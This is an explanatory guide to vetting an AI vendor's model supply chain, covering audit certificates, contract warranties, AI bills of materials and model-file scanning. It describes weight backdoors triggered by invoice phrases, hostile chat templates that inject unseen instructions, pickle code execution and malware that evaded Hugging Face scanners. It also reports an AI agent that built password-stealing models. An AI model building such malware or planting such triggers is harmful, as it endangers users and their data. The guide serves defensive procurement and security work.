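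Ncontracts (2026) asked financial firms about AI in *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026*. Seventy-two per cent were only partly aware of which vendors used it, and another 16 per cent hadn't assessed this. About half collected documents from vendors on their use of AI, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and 41 per cent added language on AI to contracts. In 63 per cent of the firms, one or two full-time employees ran the whole vendor-risk programme. The survey had only 173 respondents, according to Ncontracts' announcement (2026).

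Companies that sell vendor-risk software sponsored both surveys. Ncontracts sells to financial firms, and ProcessUnity, which published the Ponemon results, sells to companies generally. Both gain if buyers believe their current methods are inadequate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. KPMG also sells help with vendor-risk reviews. Its *Global third party risk management survey* reports that most organisations outsource separate, high-volume tasks such as due-diligence questionnaires. The first person to read Clerkwell's twenty answers may therefore be a contractor with a long queue of questionnaires, who checks that every box is filled in.

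### What certificates cover

Agencies in the GovAI study often used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a shortcut for judging a vendor. Clerkwell will probably attach some of these documents to its answers. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a similar standard for managing AI.

| Document | What the outside auditor examines | Closest it comes to the model |
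|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | Whether the vendor has suitable controls on one date | A rule on approving and logging changes, if the vendor has one |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | Whether those controls also worked over a period, often six to twelve months | A sample of actual changes checked against that rule |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the vendor runs a system for finding and treating security risks | Controls on suppliers and the technology supply chain |
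| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the vendor runs a comparable system for its AI | Processes for recording where data came from and for dealing with suppliers |

A SOC 2 report always covers security, but availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing are optional. Clerkwell may exclude Oxbow's controls from the audit, in which case the report lists the controls that Clerkwell assumes Oxbow has. Tarn should read that list. The model's publishers won't normally appear in the report.

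The vendor defines the scope of each of the two ISO certificates, which might be one product or one office. Tarn should ask for that scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists which of the standard's controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. ISO 42001 is the most relevant of the three because its reference controls cover the origin of data. But the auditor checks that Clerkwell has a process for recording origin and follows it, so a record such as "fine-tuned by fen-tunes, training data unknown" could pass.

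None of these documents identifies a model's lineage, because they assess how a company works and the lineage is a fact about a particular file. Clerkwell could replace its model every month, correctly log each change and keep all its certificates. Extending the audit could close some of the gap. PwC suggests adding AI-focused addenda to SOC 2 reports, and Tarn could request one in which the auditor picks several dates and compares the model in Clerkwell's records with the file on Oxbow's machines. That would be good evidence that the records are accurate, but it wouldn't reveal what fen-tunes did.

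### Terms that make an answer worth more

A vendor's answers may have no contractual force by default, because many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause that excludes statements made before signing. Tarn should therefore attach the twenty answers to the contract and have Clerkwell warrant that they are true. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Rubin, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for adding AI terms to an existing services agreement.

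Vendors' own contracts rarely go this far. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Only 17 per cent of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent of contracts for online software in general. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample. Public buyers don't seem to negotiate much more. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. It found that 77 per cent were boilerplate and 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties.

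A recent federal clause shows what a buyer with more power can demand. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the General Services Administration's (GSA) March draft would have required American AI systems, and a revised version took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal acquisition rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June draft in detail, but GSA made changes after public comment, so anyone copying the wording should start from the October text.

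**Warranty of origin.** Clerkwell can promise that the model handling Tarn's data comes from a named repository and revision, since it can check this with Oxbow. Its knowledge of the rest of the lineage depends on tags that other people typed, so an honest promise would cover only what Clerkwell knows. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* advises vendors to work out which measures they "can and cannot honestly provide". Tarn could still insist on an unqualified warranty of the whole lineage. If Clerkwell signed, it would bear the risk of being wrong, but Tarn couldn't tell whether Clerkwell had investigated the lineage or just accepted the risk.

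**Duties for subcontractors.** Under GSA's June draft, the main contractor has to pass the terms on to the developers, operators, integrators and service providers in its chain, or get signed statements (attestations) that they have complied. Oxbow could sign either document, but nobody is likely to sign for fen-tunes or smallbits. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies concerned that the revised clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

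An article in the National Law Review recommends that the vendor accept responsibility for what its subprocessors do or fail to do. Tarn should extend this term to the publishers of any model Clerkwell chooses, because they aren't subprocessors.

The June draft requires contractors to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, and to let the government use the successor alongside the old model for a minimum evaluation period. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the same structure for private contracts but warns that most buyers lack GSA's bargaining power. During the overlap, Tarn could run the same closed claims through both models and compare the results. But Clerkwell can only give notice of changes it knows about, so the contract should also require a fixed model revision.

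**Audit rights.** Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, on Australian government contracts, notes that suppliers may not currently monitor their supply chains in an auditable way. The contract should therefore list the records Clerkwell must keep from the first day, including the model file, the date it entered service and Oxbow's log of what it loaded. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* recommends audit rights for cases where inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure. Tarn would do better with a right to audit once a year, whether or not there has been a failure, because it may not otherwise discover the inaccuracy.

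**Escrow and confidential disclosure.** Clerkwell may regard its choice of model as a trade secret. If a vendor can't disclose something directly, Foley suggests escrow, a third-party security review or tiered disclosure under stricter confidentiality. Under escrow, Clerkwell would deposit the details with an independent agent, who would release them to Tarn in agreed circumstances, such as a security incident or Clerkwell's bankruptcy. Clerkwell could also deposit the model file, which would preserve a copy if smallbits deleted the repository. GSA's draft exempts contractors from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets. A private vendor might ask for a similar exemption, and Tarn should make sure it doesn't cover the model's name or revision.

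**Indemnity.** With an indemnity, Clerkwell agrees to cover certain costs if an outsider makes a claim against Tarn. For example, the owner of the letters that fen-tunes used might sue for copyright infringement. Tarn wouldn't have to show that Clerkwell knew about the letters. In Mack's data, only 33 per cent of AI vendors indemnified customers against third-party intellectual property claims. The indemnity wouldn't cover Tarn's own losses, such as money paid out on bad claims, unless the parties added them.

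### What a warranty proves

A warranty can be evidence if a false one would be expensive enough that the vendor has reason to check before signing. Suppose it would cost Clerkwell $15,000 in staff time to trace its model's lineage properly. If it doesn't check, there is a one-in-four chance that its answer is wrong. Someone would discover a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, and Clerkwell would then lose $200,000 in damages or cancelled business. The expected cost of signing without checking is:

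0.25 × 0.20 × $200,000 = $10,000

Clerkwell saves money by not checking. Now suppose that Tarn has a yearly audit right, which raises the chance of discovery to 80 per cent:

0.25 × 0.80 × $200,000 = $40,000

Checking is now cheaper, so the same warranty is better evidence that Clerkwell did some work. The figures are invented and few sales teams calculate this way, but Clerkwell has little reason to check a promise that nobody will test. Liability caps, which appear in 88 per cent of the AI contracts in Mack's data, weaken the incentive further by limiting what Clerkwell can lose.

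A warranty of origin might do little to protect a buyer from the backdoor in the earlier example, which is triggered by an odd phrase on an invoice. Suppose fen-tunes did plant it, and Tarn pays out $900,000 on false invoices. Clerkwell's warranty is still true, because the files came from the named repository and nobody altered them afterwards, so Tarn has no claim under it.

If Clerkwell had also warranted that the model contained no hidden behaviour, Tarn would have a claim. But Clerkwell had no reliable way to check this when it signed, so the warranty would have worked as insurance without giving Tarn any evidence about the file. Tarn would also have to notice the pattern in the invoices and use the exact model file and the logs to show that the phrase caused the recommendations. With a liability cap of $200,000, it would recover less than a quarter of its loss, and only if Clerkwell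 could pay. Foley similarly cautions that a vendor's own attestation may not be verifiable enough for high-stakes litigation or a forensic investigation.

Tarn probably can't get every term it wants. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. If Clerkwell is a small company, a large claim could bankrupt it, so a generous indemnity may be worth less than it looks. Tarn would usually do better to use its bargaining power to get a fixed revision, a trial period before each model change and access to Oxbow's records, all of which can reveal a problem before Tarn loses any money.

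## Bills of materials for AI and how complete they are

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Manufacturers have used them for about a century, and software companies adopted the idea so that customers could see which outside components a program contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a file that both people and programs can read, and it is most useful when somebody finds a fault in a shared component. The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the flawed library as a hidden dependency. A company could search its SBOMs for the library, but without them it had to ask every supplier.

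An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. It could give Tarn Mutual several of the twenty answers, such as the repository, revision, hash and licence, in one file that Tarn can search and compare with the next version. A contract can require Clerkwell to deliver the file, but how useful the file is depends on which fields it has and where their contents came from.

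### What the G7 agencies recommend

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies, published a list of "minimum elements" for an SBOM for AI. The elements are voluntary and add to those for an ordinary SBOM. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following the list could help a company meet some of its duties under the EU AI Act. The Act doesn't require a bill of materials.

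The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters. Ten elements are metadata about the bill itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. Nine describe the whole system, including where data flows, so Clerkwell would list there that claim files go to Oxbow Compute. Thirteen describe each model, and ten describe each dataset. The remaining clusters are infrastructure (two elements), security properties (four) and performance indicators (two).

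The models cluster matters most for a product built on a hub model:

| Element | What the vendor enters |
|---|---|
| Name | The name the producer gave the model |
| Identifier | A unique key for looking the model up in databases |
| Version | The producer's version label, or "unknown" |
| Timestamp | The date of the latest update |
| Producer | Whoever made the model; several names are allowed |
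| Description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage |
| Hash value | The hash of the weights or another model file |
| Hash algorithm | The method that produced the hash, such as SHA-256 |
| Properties | Architecture, size and similar details |
| Input-output properties | Types of data handled and how much text fits in at once |
| Training properties | Training methods, usually as a link to documentation |
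| Licence | The licence type or a link to the text |
| External references | Links to the model card, papers and other documents |

The hash and its algorithm each have their own element, but a model's lineage goes in the description, along with its capabilities and limitations. A program can compare two hashes instantly but can't do much with a sentence like "a lightweight version of a popular claims model". The metadata cluster has a better place for lineage, an element called "dependency relationship", which can record that one component is largely derived from another. However, the agencies wrote that element with ordinary software in mind and put their examples of model lineage under the description. A vendor could therefore follow the guidance and still record lineage in a form that no program can search reliably.

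The producer element has a similar weakness. Clerkwell could list Calder Lab, fen-tunes and smallbits together, and Tarn wouldn't know who did what. For software in general, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency and its partners published in July, allows only one producer per component. Tarn should ask for a separate entry for each earlier model, with one producer per entry, so that it can match each name to one step.

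The general rules also cover AI software, but they let a vendor leave out "non-code files". Clerkwell could argue that weights are numbers, not code, and send a valid SBOM that lists every library in its application but omits the model. Tarn therefore has to ask explicitly for the model to be included.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that the G7 list can't be a baseline because nothing on it is mandatory, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for vendors to complete consistently. Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs. Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats works on bills of materials, was more positive in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. He estimated that the list covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed, though he thought it dealt poorly with what happens while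 a system is running.

Friedman and Leiserson offer a shorter starting list of 21 fields, nine of them about models. Lineage has its own field, and a model's supplier and origin are listed separately. In Tarn's case, smallbits would be the supplier and Calder Lab the origin, a distinction that the G7's single producer element can blur. They acknowledge that lineage is hard to state precisely when a model has been heavily retrained or merged from several others, and they want vendors to record such gaps as "known unknowns" instead of dropping the field. For a buyer like Tarn, their list is the better template because it is short enough for a small vendor to complete and keeps the fields that matter most for a hub model.

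### How the two standard formats record a model

The G7 agencies didn't prescribe a file format, and two are in wide use. The OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, started CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation hosts SPDX. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in version 1.5, in June 2023, and SPDX did the same in version 3.0, in 2024.

CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model". The name, version, licence and hashes go in the same fields as for a software library. The "modelCard" section holds the task, architecture, datasets, test results and limitations. The "pedigree" section records lineage as a list of ancestors, each with its own name, version and links. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* is a text-to-speech model whose ancestor is a model that predicts speech sounds. Its training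 data appears as a separate component, and the model's entry points to it.

SPDX gives the base model and the derivative their own entries, and a separate statement records that one descends from the other. A program can follow the lineage in either format, but not in the G7's free-text description.

A CycloneDX entry for Tarn's model, without the brackets and quotation marks, might contain the following:

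| Field | Model in use | Its ancestor | That model's ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Calder-30B-Claims, 4-bit | Calder-30B-Claims | Calder-30B |
| Publisher | smallbits, real name unknown | fen-tunes, real name unknown | Calder Lab |
| Revision | 7c1e04… | Unknown | Unknown |
| SHA-256 hash | 9f42c0…, computed at Oxbow | Unknown | Unknown |
| Licence | None declared | Apache 2.0 | Calder Community Licence |
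| Training data | None, converted only | Insurance letters, source unknown | Public summary only |
| Basis for the lineage | Tag typed by smallbits | Tag typed by fen-tunes | Not applicable |

This is a good bill, even though it contains "unknown" seven times. The revisions of the two ancestors are missing because a base-model tag identifies a repository but not a particular state of it. The last row isn't a standard field, but Clerkwell can add it as a note so that Tarn doesn't mistake a stranger's tag for something Clerkwell has checked.

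CISA also asks whoever writes a bill to state whether a missing fact is unknown or withheld. Tarn could negotiate to see a withheld fact but not an unknown one, and it couldn't tell from a blank field which kind was missing.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, point out that CycloneDX and SPDX create no cryptographic link between a model and its description, so a bill alone can't show that the model has stayed the same. To use the hash in the table as evidence, someone has to compute the hash of the actual file and compare the two. A signature on the bill would show who issued it, but the information in the bill could still be wrong.

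### What 97,940 generated bills contained

Clerkwell is unlikely to type all this by hand, because free tools can produce a bill from a model's hub page. Erfan and colleagues measured how much information such bills contain. From their snapshot of 2.9 million models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent. Text-generation models like Tarn's made up 84 per cent of this sample. For each model, they ran a generator from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which reads the repository's tags, model card, licence and configuration files and writes what it finds into a CycloneDX file. The researchers did not fill any gaps.

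The generator also scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates a score for each:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

It then adds the five scores and multiplies the sum by a penalty factor. The penalty cuts the total by 10 per cent if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20 per cent if four or more are. It cuts another 5 per cent if five or more fields rated important rather than critical are missing.

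The average bill's score, before penalties, works out as follows:

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average in the study was 54.31. Taking 5 per cent off 57 gives 54.15, so this average is about what one would expect if nearly every bill received the smallest penalty.

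The results for individual fields are more useful to a buyer than the total. Seventy-three per cent of the bills included a licence, 39 per cent named a dataset, 17 per cent listed technical limitations and 10 per cent included an assessment of safety risks. Almost every bill had something in the description field, but it was usually a placeholder. Only 211 bills, or 0.22 per cent, had a meaningful description. Under the G7 scheme, a vendor would put the lineage in that field.

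### Why a valid bill can be nearly empty

A bill is valid if a program can read it and it has the expected structure. The four required fields are the format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the bill's version. All four describe the bill, so the generator can fill them in without any information about the model. Every bill in the study received the full 20 points for them.

The lowest results show how little a bill can contain and still get a respectable score. The worst bills had 71.5 per cent of the basic facts, 6 per cent of the model-card fields and half of the external references. A bill with the minimum in every category would get:

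20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1

After the 5 per cent penalty, the score is 46.6, which equals the lowest in the study. The average bill scored less than eight points higher. If Clerkwell told Tarn that its bill was "54 per cent complete", Tarn might think it contained half of the important information, but most of those points come from fields that are present for almost any model on the hub.

Some fields are probably empty because of the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 bills. Some publishers had probably described an intended use in ordinary prose that the generator didn't recognise. The metadata scores are also suspicious, since nearly every bill scored exactly 40 per cent. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their figures are therefore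 a good measure of what a buyer gets when a vendor runs this tool and forwards the result, but a poor measure of how much publishers disclose.

Another tool might have given different results. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which generators for ordinary software often produced different bills from the same input. Tarn should check the name and version of the tool that produced each bill, both G7 metadata elements, before it treats a difference between two bills as a change in the product.

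The sample also favours models that people use. Calder-30B-Claims may be a niche model with a few dozen downloads. Such a model wouldn't have been in the sample, and its page could easily be less detailed than average. Within the sample, a link to a research paper was a fairly good sign of a more complete bill. Technical limitations were listed in 49 per cent of the bills for models that had both a paper and a named dataset, compared with 7 per cent for models that had neither.

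Even a bill with a perfect score would lack the facts Tarn most needs, because the fields that Erfan and colleagues report include neither a base model nor a hash of the weights. A high score can also be misleading. The highest in the study was 68.7, reached by 269 models, many of them quantised copies of well-known models. The people who made the copies may have reused the original model card. If smallbits did that, the bill for its copy would look well documented, but the test results and limitations in it would describe the model that fen-tunes published.

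### How a bill picks up a wrong lineage or licence

A generator reads only the repository it is pointed at. It takes the model's lineage from the base-model tag, so any mistake in the tag ends up in the bill. A wrong tag is worse for Tarn than a missing one, because people are less likely to question a plausible entry than a blank field. A bill with either flaw would still be valid and would lose no points under the scoring method above.

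Licence terms can disappear in much the same way. Suppose the Calder Community Licence permits commercial use but forbids using the model to decide insurance claims without human review, and requires anyone who publishes a derivative to pass that condition on. When fen-tunes published Calder-30B-Claims, it chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no such condition, from the hub's menu. smallbits declared no licence at all. Clerkwell then sold the assistant to Tarn under its own terms of service, which don't mention the model. After these three steps the condition is missing, although fen-tunes had no right to remove it. Tarn's staff review every proposal today, but if they began to approve them automatically, Tarn could break Calder Lab's rule without ever having seen it.

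If a bill covered only the model in use, its licence field would read "none declared". Listing a licence for every ancestor, as the bill for Tarn above does, lets a reader see the conflict between Apache 2.0 and the Calder licence. CISA added a licence field to its general minimum elements this year, partly because incorrect licence information can affect whether an organisation can rely on the software. Erfan and colleagues also cite earlier research that found possible conflicts between the licences of Hugging Face models and those of software projects that used them.

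It is often impossible to complete that row. If each of the three repositories had a 73 per cent chance of declaring a licence, and the chances were independent, all three would do so only 39 per cent of the time:

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.39

The real figure could be higher because people who make derivatives often copy the licence tag along with the rest of the page. But it could be lower for little-used models, since the 73 per cent applies only to models with more than 100 downloads. Even when a model is well documented in other respects, its bill may lack a licence. Among text-generation models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, only 64 per cent of the bills included a licence, compared with 84 per cent for those with a named dataset but no paper.

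Clerkwell can do better than the generator by opening each ancestor's page and saving the licence text. This would take less than an hour, since there are only two ancestors. It should do this when it chooses the model, because the pages may change or disappear later.

### What a bill is worth as evidence

One objection to a bill of materials is that it is just another written answer from the vendor. In CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that minimum elements create visibility but not assurance: "They tell the buyer what the vendor says exists." Clerkwell could send Tarn a detailed bill for the smallbits copy while Oxbow was running something else. A bill that was correct in March could also be wrong by September. Radanliev and colleagues also warn that someone could alter an unsigned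 bill on its way to the buyer.

Friedman and Leiserson write that a bill of materials shows what a system is built from but can't fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment. If fen-tunes had planted a backdoor in the claims model, even a correct bill from Clerkwell would have looked the same.

A bill isn't proof, as the objection says, but its claims are specific enough to be disproved, unlike those in most written answers. Nobody can disprove "we use a leading open-weight model". If the bill contains a hash, Tarn can ask Oxbow to compute the hash of the file it has loaded and check whether the two match. Tarn can also compare the bill's hash with the one for the same revision on the hub, without anyone's help. Friedman and Leiserson note that a mismatch between a bill and the product can be a breach of contract on its face, so Tarn wouldn't have to argue about what Clerkwell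 meant.

Tarn can check only some of the fields this way. It can confirm the repository, revision, hash and declared licence in an afternoon. It can confirm that smallbits named a certain base model in a tag, but not that the tag is true. It cannot check that fen-tunes trained only on insurance letters. The base model and training data fields therefore deserve no more trust than questionnaire answers, even though a structured file makes them look more official.

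The bill is also better evidence if it comes from the running system rather than the hub page. The "generation context" element in the G7 list records the stage at which the author produced the bill and the information available then. Radanliev and colleagues built a pipeline that inspects a model before it loads, while it runs and afterwards, and records details such as the file's checksum (a value computed from it, like a hash). They tested it in a simulated research environment on a small model that predicts cancer outcomes, so their results don't show how well it would work on a 60-gigabyte language model at a commercial host. Oxbow wouldn't need such an elaborate system, because it could compute the hash each time it loads the model and send it to Clerkwell for the bill.

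A bill also helps when something goes wrong. CISA reports that organisations with SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability much faster than those without, because they can search for the component. Suppose security researchers announce in November that the fen-tunes account has been publishing sabotaged models. Tarn has 60 vendors whose products use AI, and needs to know which are affected. If it had to send questionnaires, it might wait months for some replies.

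If Tarn has the bills, it can search them for "fen-tunes" the same morning. Searching for the sabotaged file's hash wouldn't find Clerkwell's product, because the quantised copy has a different hash, but searching the ancestor entries would. The G7's free-text lineage would make that search unreliable in an emergency, because one vendor might write "fen-tunes", another "a community fine-tune of Calder", and a third nothing.

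Tarn should keep the old bills too, since CISA recommends a new one for every version of a product. If Clerkwell stopped using the smallbits copy in September, only the earlier bill would show that a sabotaged model might have handled claims in June. For online services that change constantly, CISA suggests customers could fetch the current bill automatically instead of receiving a new file each time.

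A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the bills are complete. In CISA's scheme, a customer should be able to conclude that a component not listed in the bill is not in the product. This inference holds when the vendor has listed every component, but not when the lineage depends on tags that strangers may have left blank. An explicit "unknown" shows the customer where to follow up. If two of Tarn's 60 vendors list fen-tunes as an ancestor and another six have written "lineage unknown", Tarn knows to call all eight.

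## Scanning model files and loading them safely

Clerkwell's bill of materials can name the right file without showing whether it is safe to open. Some model files contain instructions that a computer runs when it loads the file, so a malicious file can do damage before the model answers any questions. Oxbow Compute's machines load Tarn Mutual's model and also handle the text of Tarn's claims. Questions 9 and 10 on Tarn's list, about the file format and the scanner, address this risk.

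### How opening a model can run code

The best-known problem is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions that a program follows to rebuild the object. Most of them do routine things, such as creating a number or adding it to a list. But an instruction can also import a function from the Python software on the machine, and another can call that function with whatever inputs the file supplies. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to run an operating-system command with the same permissions as the program that opened the file.

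Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 per cent) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these repositories, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. A buyer therefore can't assume that a publisher is careless or hostile because it uses pickle.

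Python code that a publisher adds to the repository is another risk. The configuration file points to this code, and the loading program runs it if the developer has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. This risk exists whatever format the weights are in, because the code can run before the program reads them.

In November 2026, the security company JFrog found an account publishing models with password-stealing code of this kind. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the models, and Hugging Face showed no warning for one of them even though it contained no weights. The hub disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

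The Hacker News (2026) reported a similar case in May, in which a fake "OpenAI privacy filter" reached first place on the hub's trending list. Within 18 hours it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, which the attackers had probably inflated. Further analysis found six more repositories with a similar Python script. At least four of them had "GGUF" in their names, so a developer who went by the format in the name would have missed the script. Clerkwell shouldn't offer a high download count as evidence of safety either.

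The chat template is a less obvious place for hostile instructions. It is a short program that arranges the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new message into the exact text that the model reads. The runtime, the software that runs the model, applies the template before every reply. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that common runtimes for GGUF files execute the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system. A hostile template can do harm without that access, because it can add text to the conversation that the user never sees.

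Suppose someone added a line to the template of Tarn's model telling it to recommend payment whenever a certain repair shop sent the invoice. The weights would be unchanged, and the assistant would behave normally on every other claim. File scans can't detect a backdoor in the weights, but anyone who opened the template could read this line.

### What safetensors and GGUF prevent

Newer formats such as safetensors store a model as data, with no instructions for the computer to execute. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of their names and shapes. The loader also rejects a file if the declared weights don't fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

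GGUF, a common format for quantised models, stores a header, a table of settings that includes the chat template, and then the weights in one file. Runtimes read only the parts that the header points to, so a GGUF file can carry a whole program after its last block of weights and still load normally. The program does not run by itself, but a person or other software could later extract and run it.

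| Format | What it holds | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Nothing, unless the loader restricts it | Any command the attacker chooses |
| Safetensors | Weights and their descriptions | Code in the weight file; extra data after the weights | Python files or a hostile template elsewhere in the repository |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and usually the chat template | Code that runs because the file loads | A hostile template; unread data after the weights |

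A faulty loader can undo any of these protections, because a malformed file may exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

The format that matters most to Tarn is the one Oxbow loads. Suppose fen-tunes published Calder-30B-Claims as pickle and smallbits converted it to GGUF. The conversion program opened the pickle, read the numbers and wrote them to a new file. Any hostile instructions in the pickle would have run on smallbits' machine, but they would not have reached the GGUF file unless they had taken over the machine and tampered with the output. Barring that, Oxbow would be safe from the pickle even though an earlier version of the model used that format.

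People who fine-tune a model often keep its format. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier described earlier had moved to safetensors.

### Loader settings and their limits

A vendor that has to use pickle can restrict what the file does when loaded. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the setting `weights_only=True` lets a file rebuild blocks of numbers and simple values but not import arbitrary functions. The developer then has to supply the model's structure separately.

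Such restrictions also block some harmless models. In tests, PickleBall, a loader that permits only the functions a given library needs, blocked all 84 malicious files but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. An engineer with a deadline may turn the restriction off when it blocks a model, so Tarn needs to see the setting in use, not just the name of the library.

The protections can also fail. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loaders that are advertised as secure and rebuild a complete model, including its structure. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run code chosen by an attacker. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning library, which stores the model's structure as JSON, a plain data format. They also surveyed practitioners and found that security-related names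 and claims in the documentation strongly influenced how safe people felt.

The settings are still useful despite these results. A flaw takes effort to find, and developers can fix it once somebody reports it, whereas an unrestricted pickle loader runs hostile code by design. But the library's version matters as much as the setting, because a vendor that sets the right option in a two-year-old copy may still have the flaw.

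### The hub's scanners and the "safe" label

Hugging Face checks files after publishers upload them. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the hub runs a general antivirus program on every file, searches for passwords and keys that publishers left in by accident, and lists suspicious imports in pickle files. Protect AI and JFrog, two security companies, contribute results from their own scanners. Other hubs may do less. Kaggle, for example, doesn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of user uploads.

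The pickle check uses PickleScan, which compares the functions a file imports with lists of harmless and dangerous ones. It classifies functions largely by name and takes little account of how the file uses them. This is a problem because safe and malicious files often import the same functions.

Qin and colleagues collected the hub's verdicts on the pickle files in their sample:

| Hugging Face's result | Files | Share of all 9,544 |
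|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Loading them calls an ordinary Python function to rebuild the model, and attackers use the same function.

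A "safe" label means that the scanner read the file and found no import that it flags as dangerous. The scan doesn't check the training data, the quality of the answers or whether the weights contain a backdoor. A vendor that reports "no warnings" may have a file that the hub never managed to scan, so Clerkwell should be able to show the scan result itself.

Malicious files can get past a hub's scanners. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe a fake language model that was on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads before their own tool caught it. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it. When opened, it connected to an outside computer and let whoever controlled that computer run commands on the machine that opened it. Many scanners are free, so attackers can test a file against them before publishing it.

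### Unsafe files and hostile files

Published counts of dangerous models differ widely. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or more than one model in a hundred. A scanner can report an issue simply because of what a file would be able to do, so these figures may overstate the number of attacks.

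The models that Nguyen and colleagues followed came from Protect AI's database, as it stood in January 2026. The researchers, mostly at Adelaide University, wanted to know whether anyone used the 16,977 flagged models. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for each model's exact name:

| Where the flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
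| Places in the code that named one | 21,313 |
| Projects containing those places | 5,040 |
| Software packages from projects that named one | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Applications on Hugging Face that used one | 1,239 |

To study how the code used the models, they then extracted the patterns that recurred around a flagged model's name in 1,156 Python files, such as a program passing the name directly to a loading function. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether the file had changed. Some programs did check a condition before loading the model, but for other purposes, such as finding out whether a copy was already on the disk.

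The researchers also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose the program to the particular weakness. Of these, 553 had no effective protection. In 272 of those, the program used a pickle-loading function that offers no protection, and in 261 it used one that offers protection but left it out or switched it off. The other 20 involved Keras and a related library, TensorFlow.

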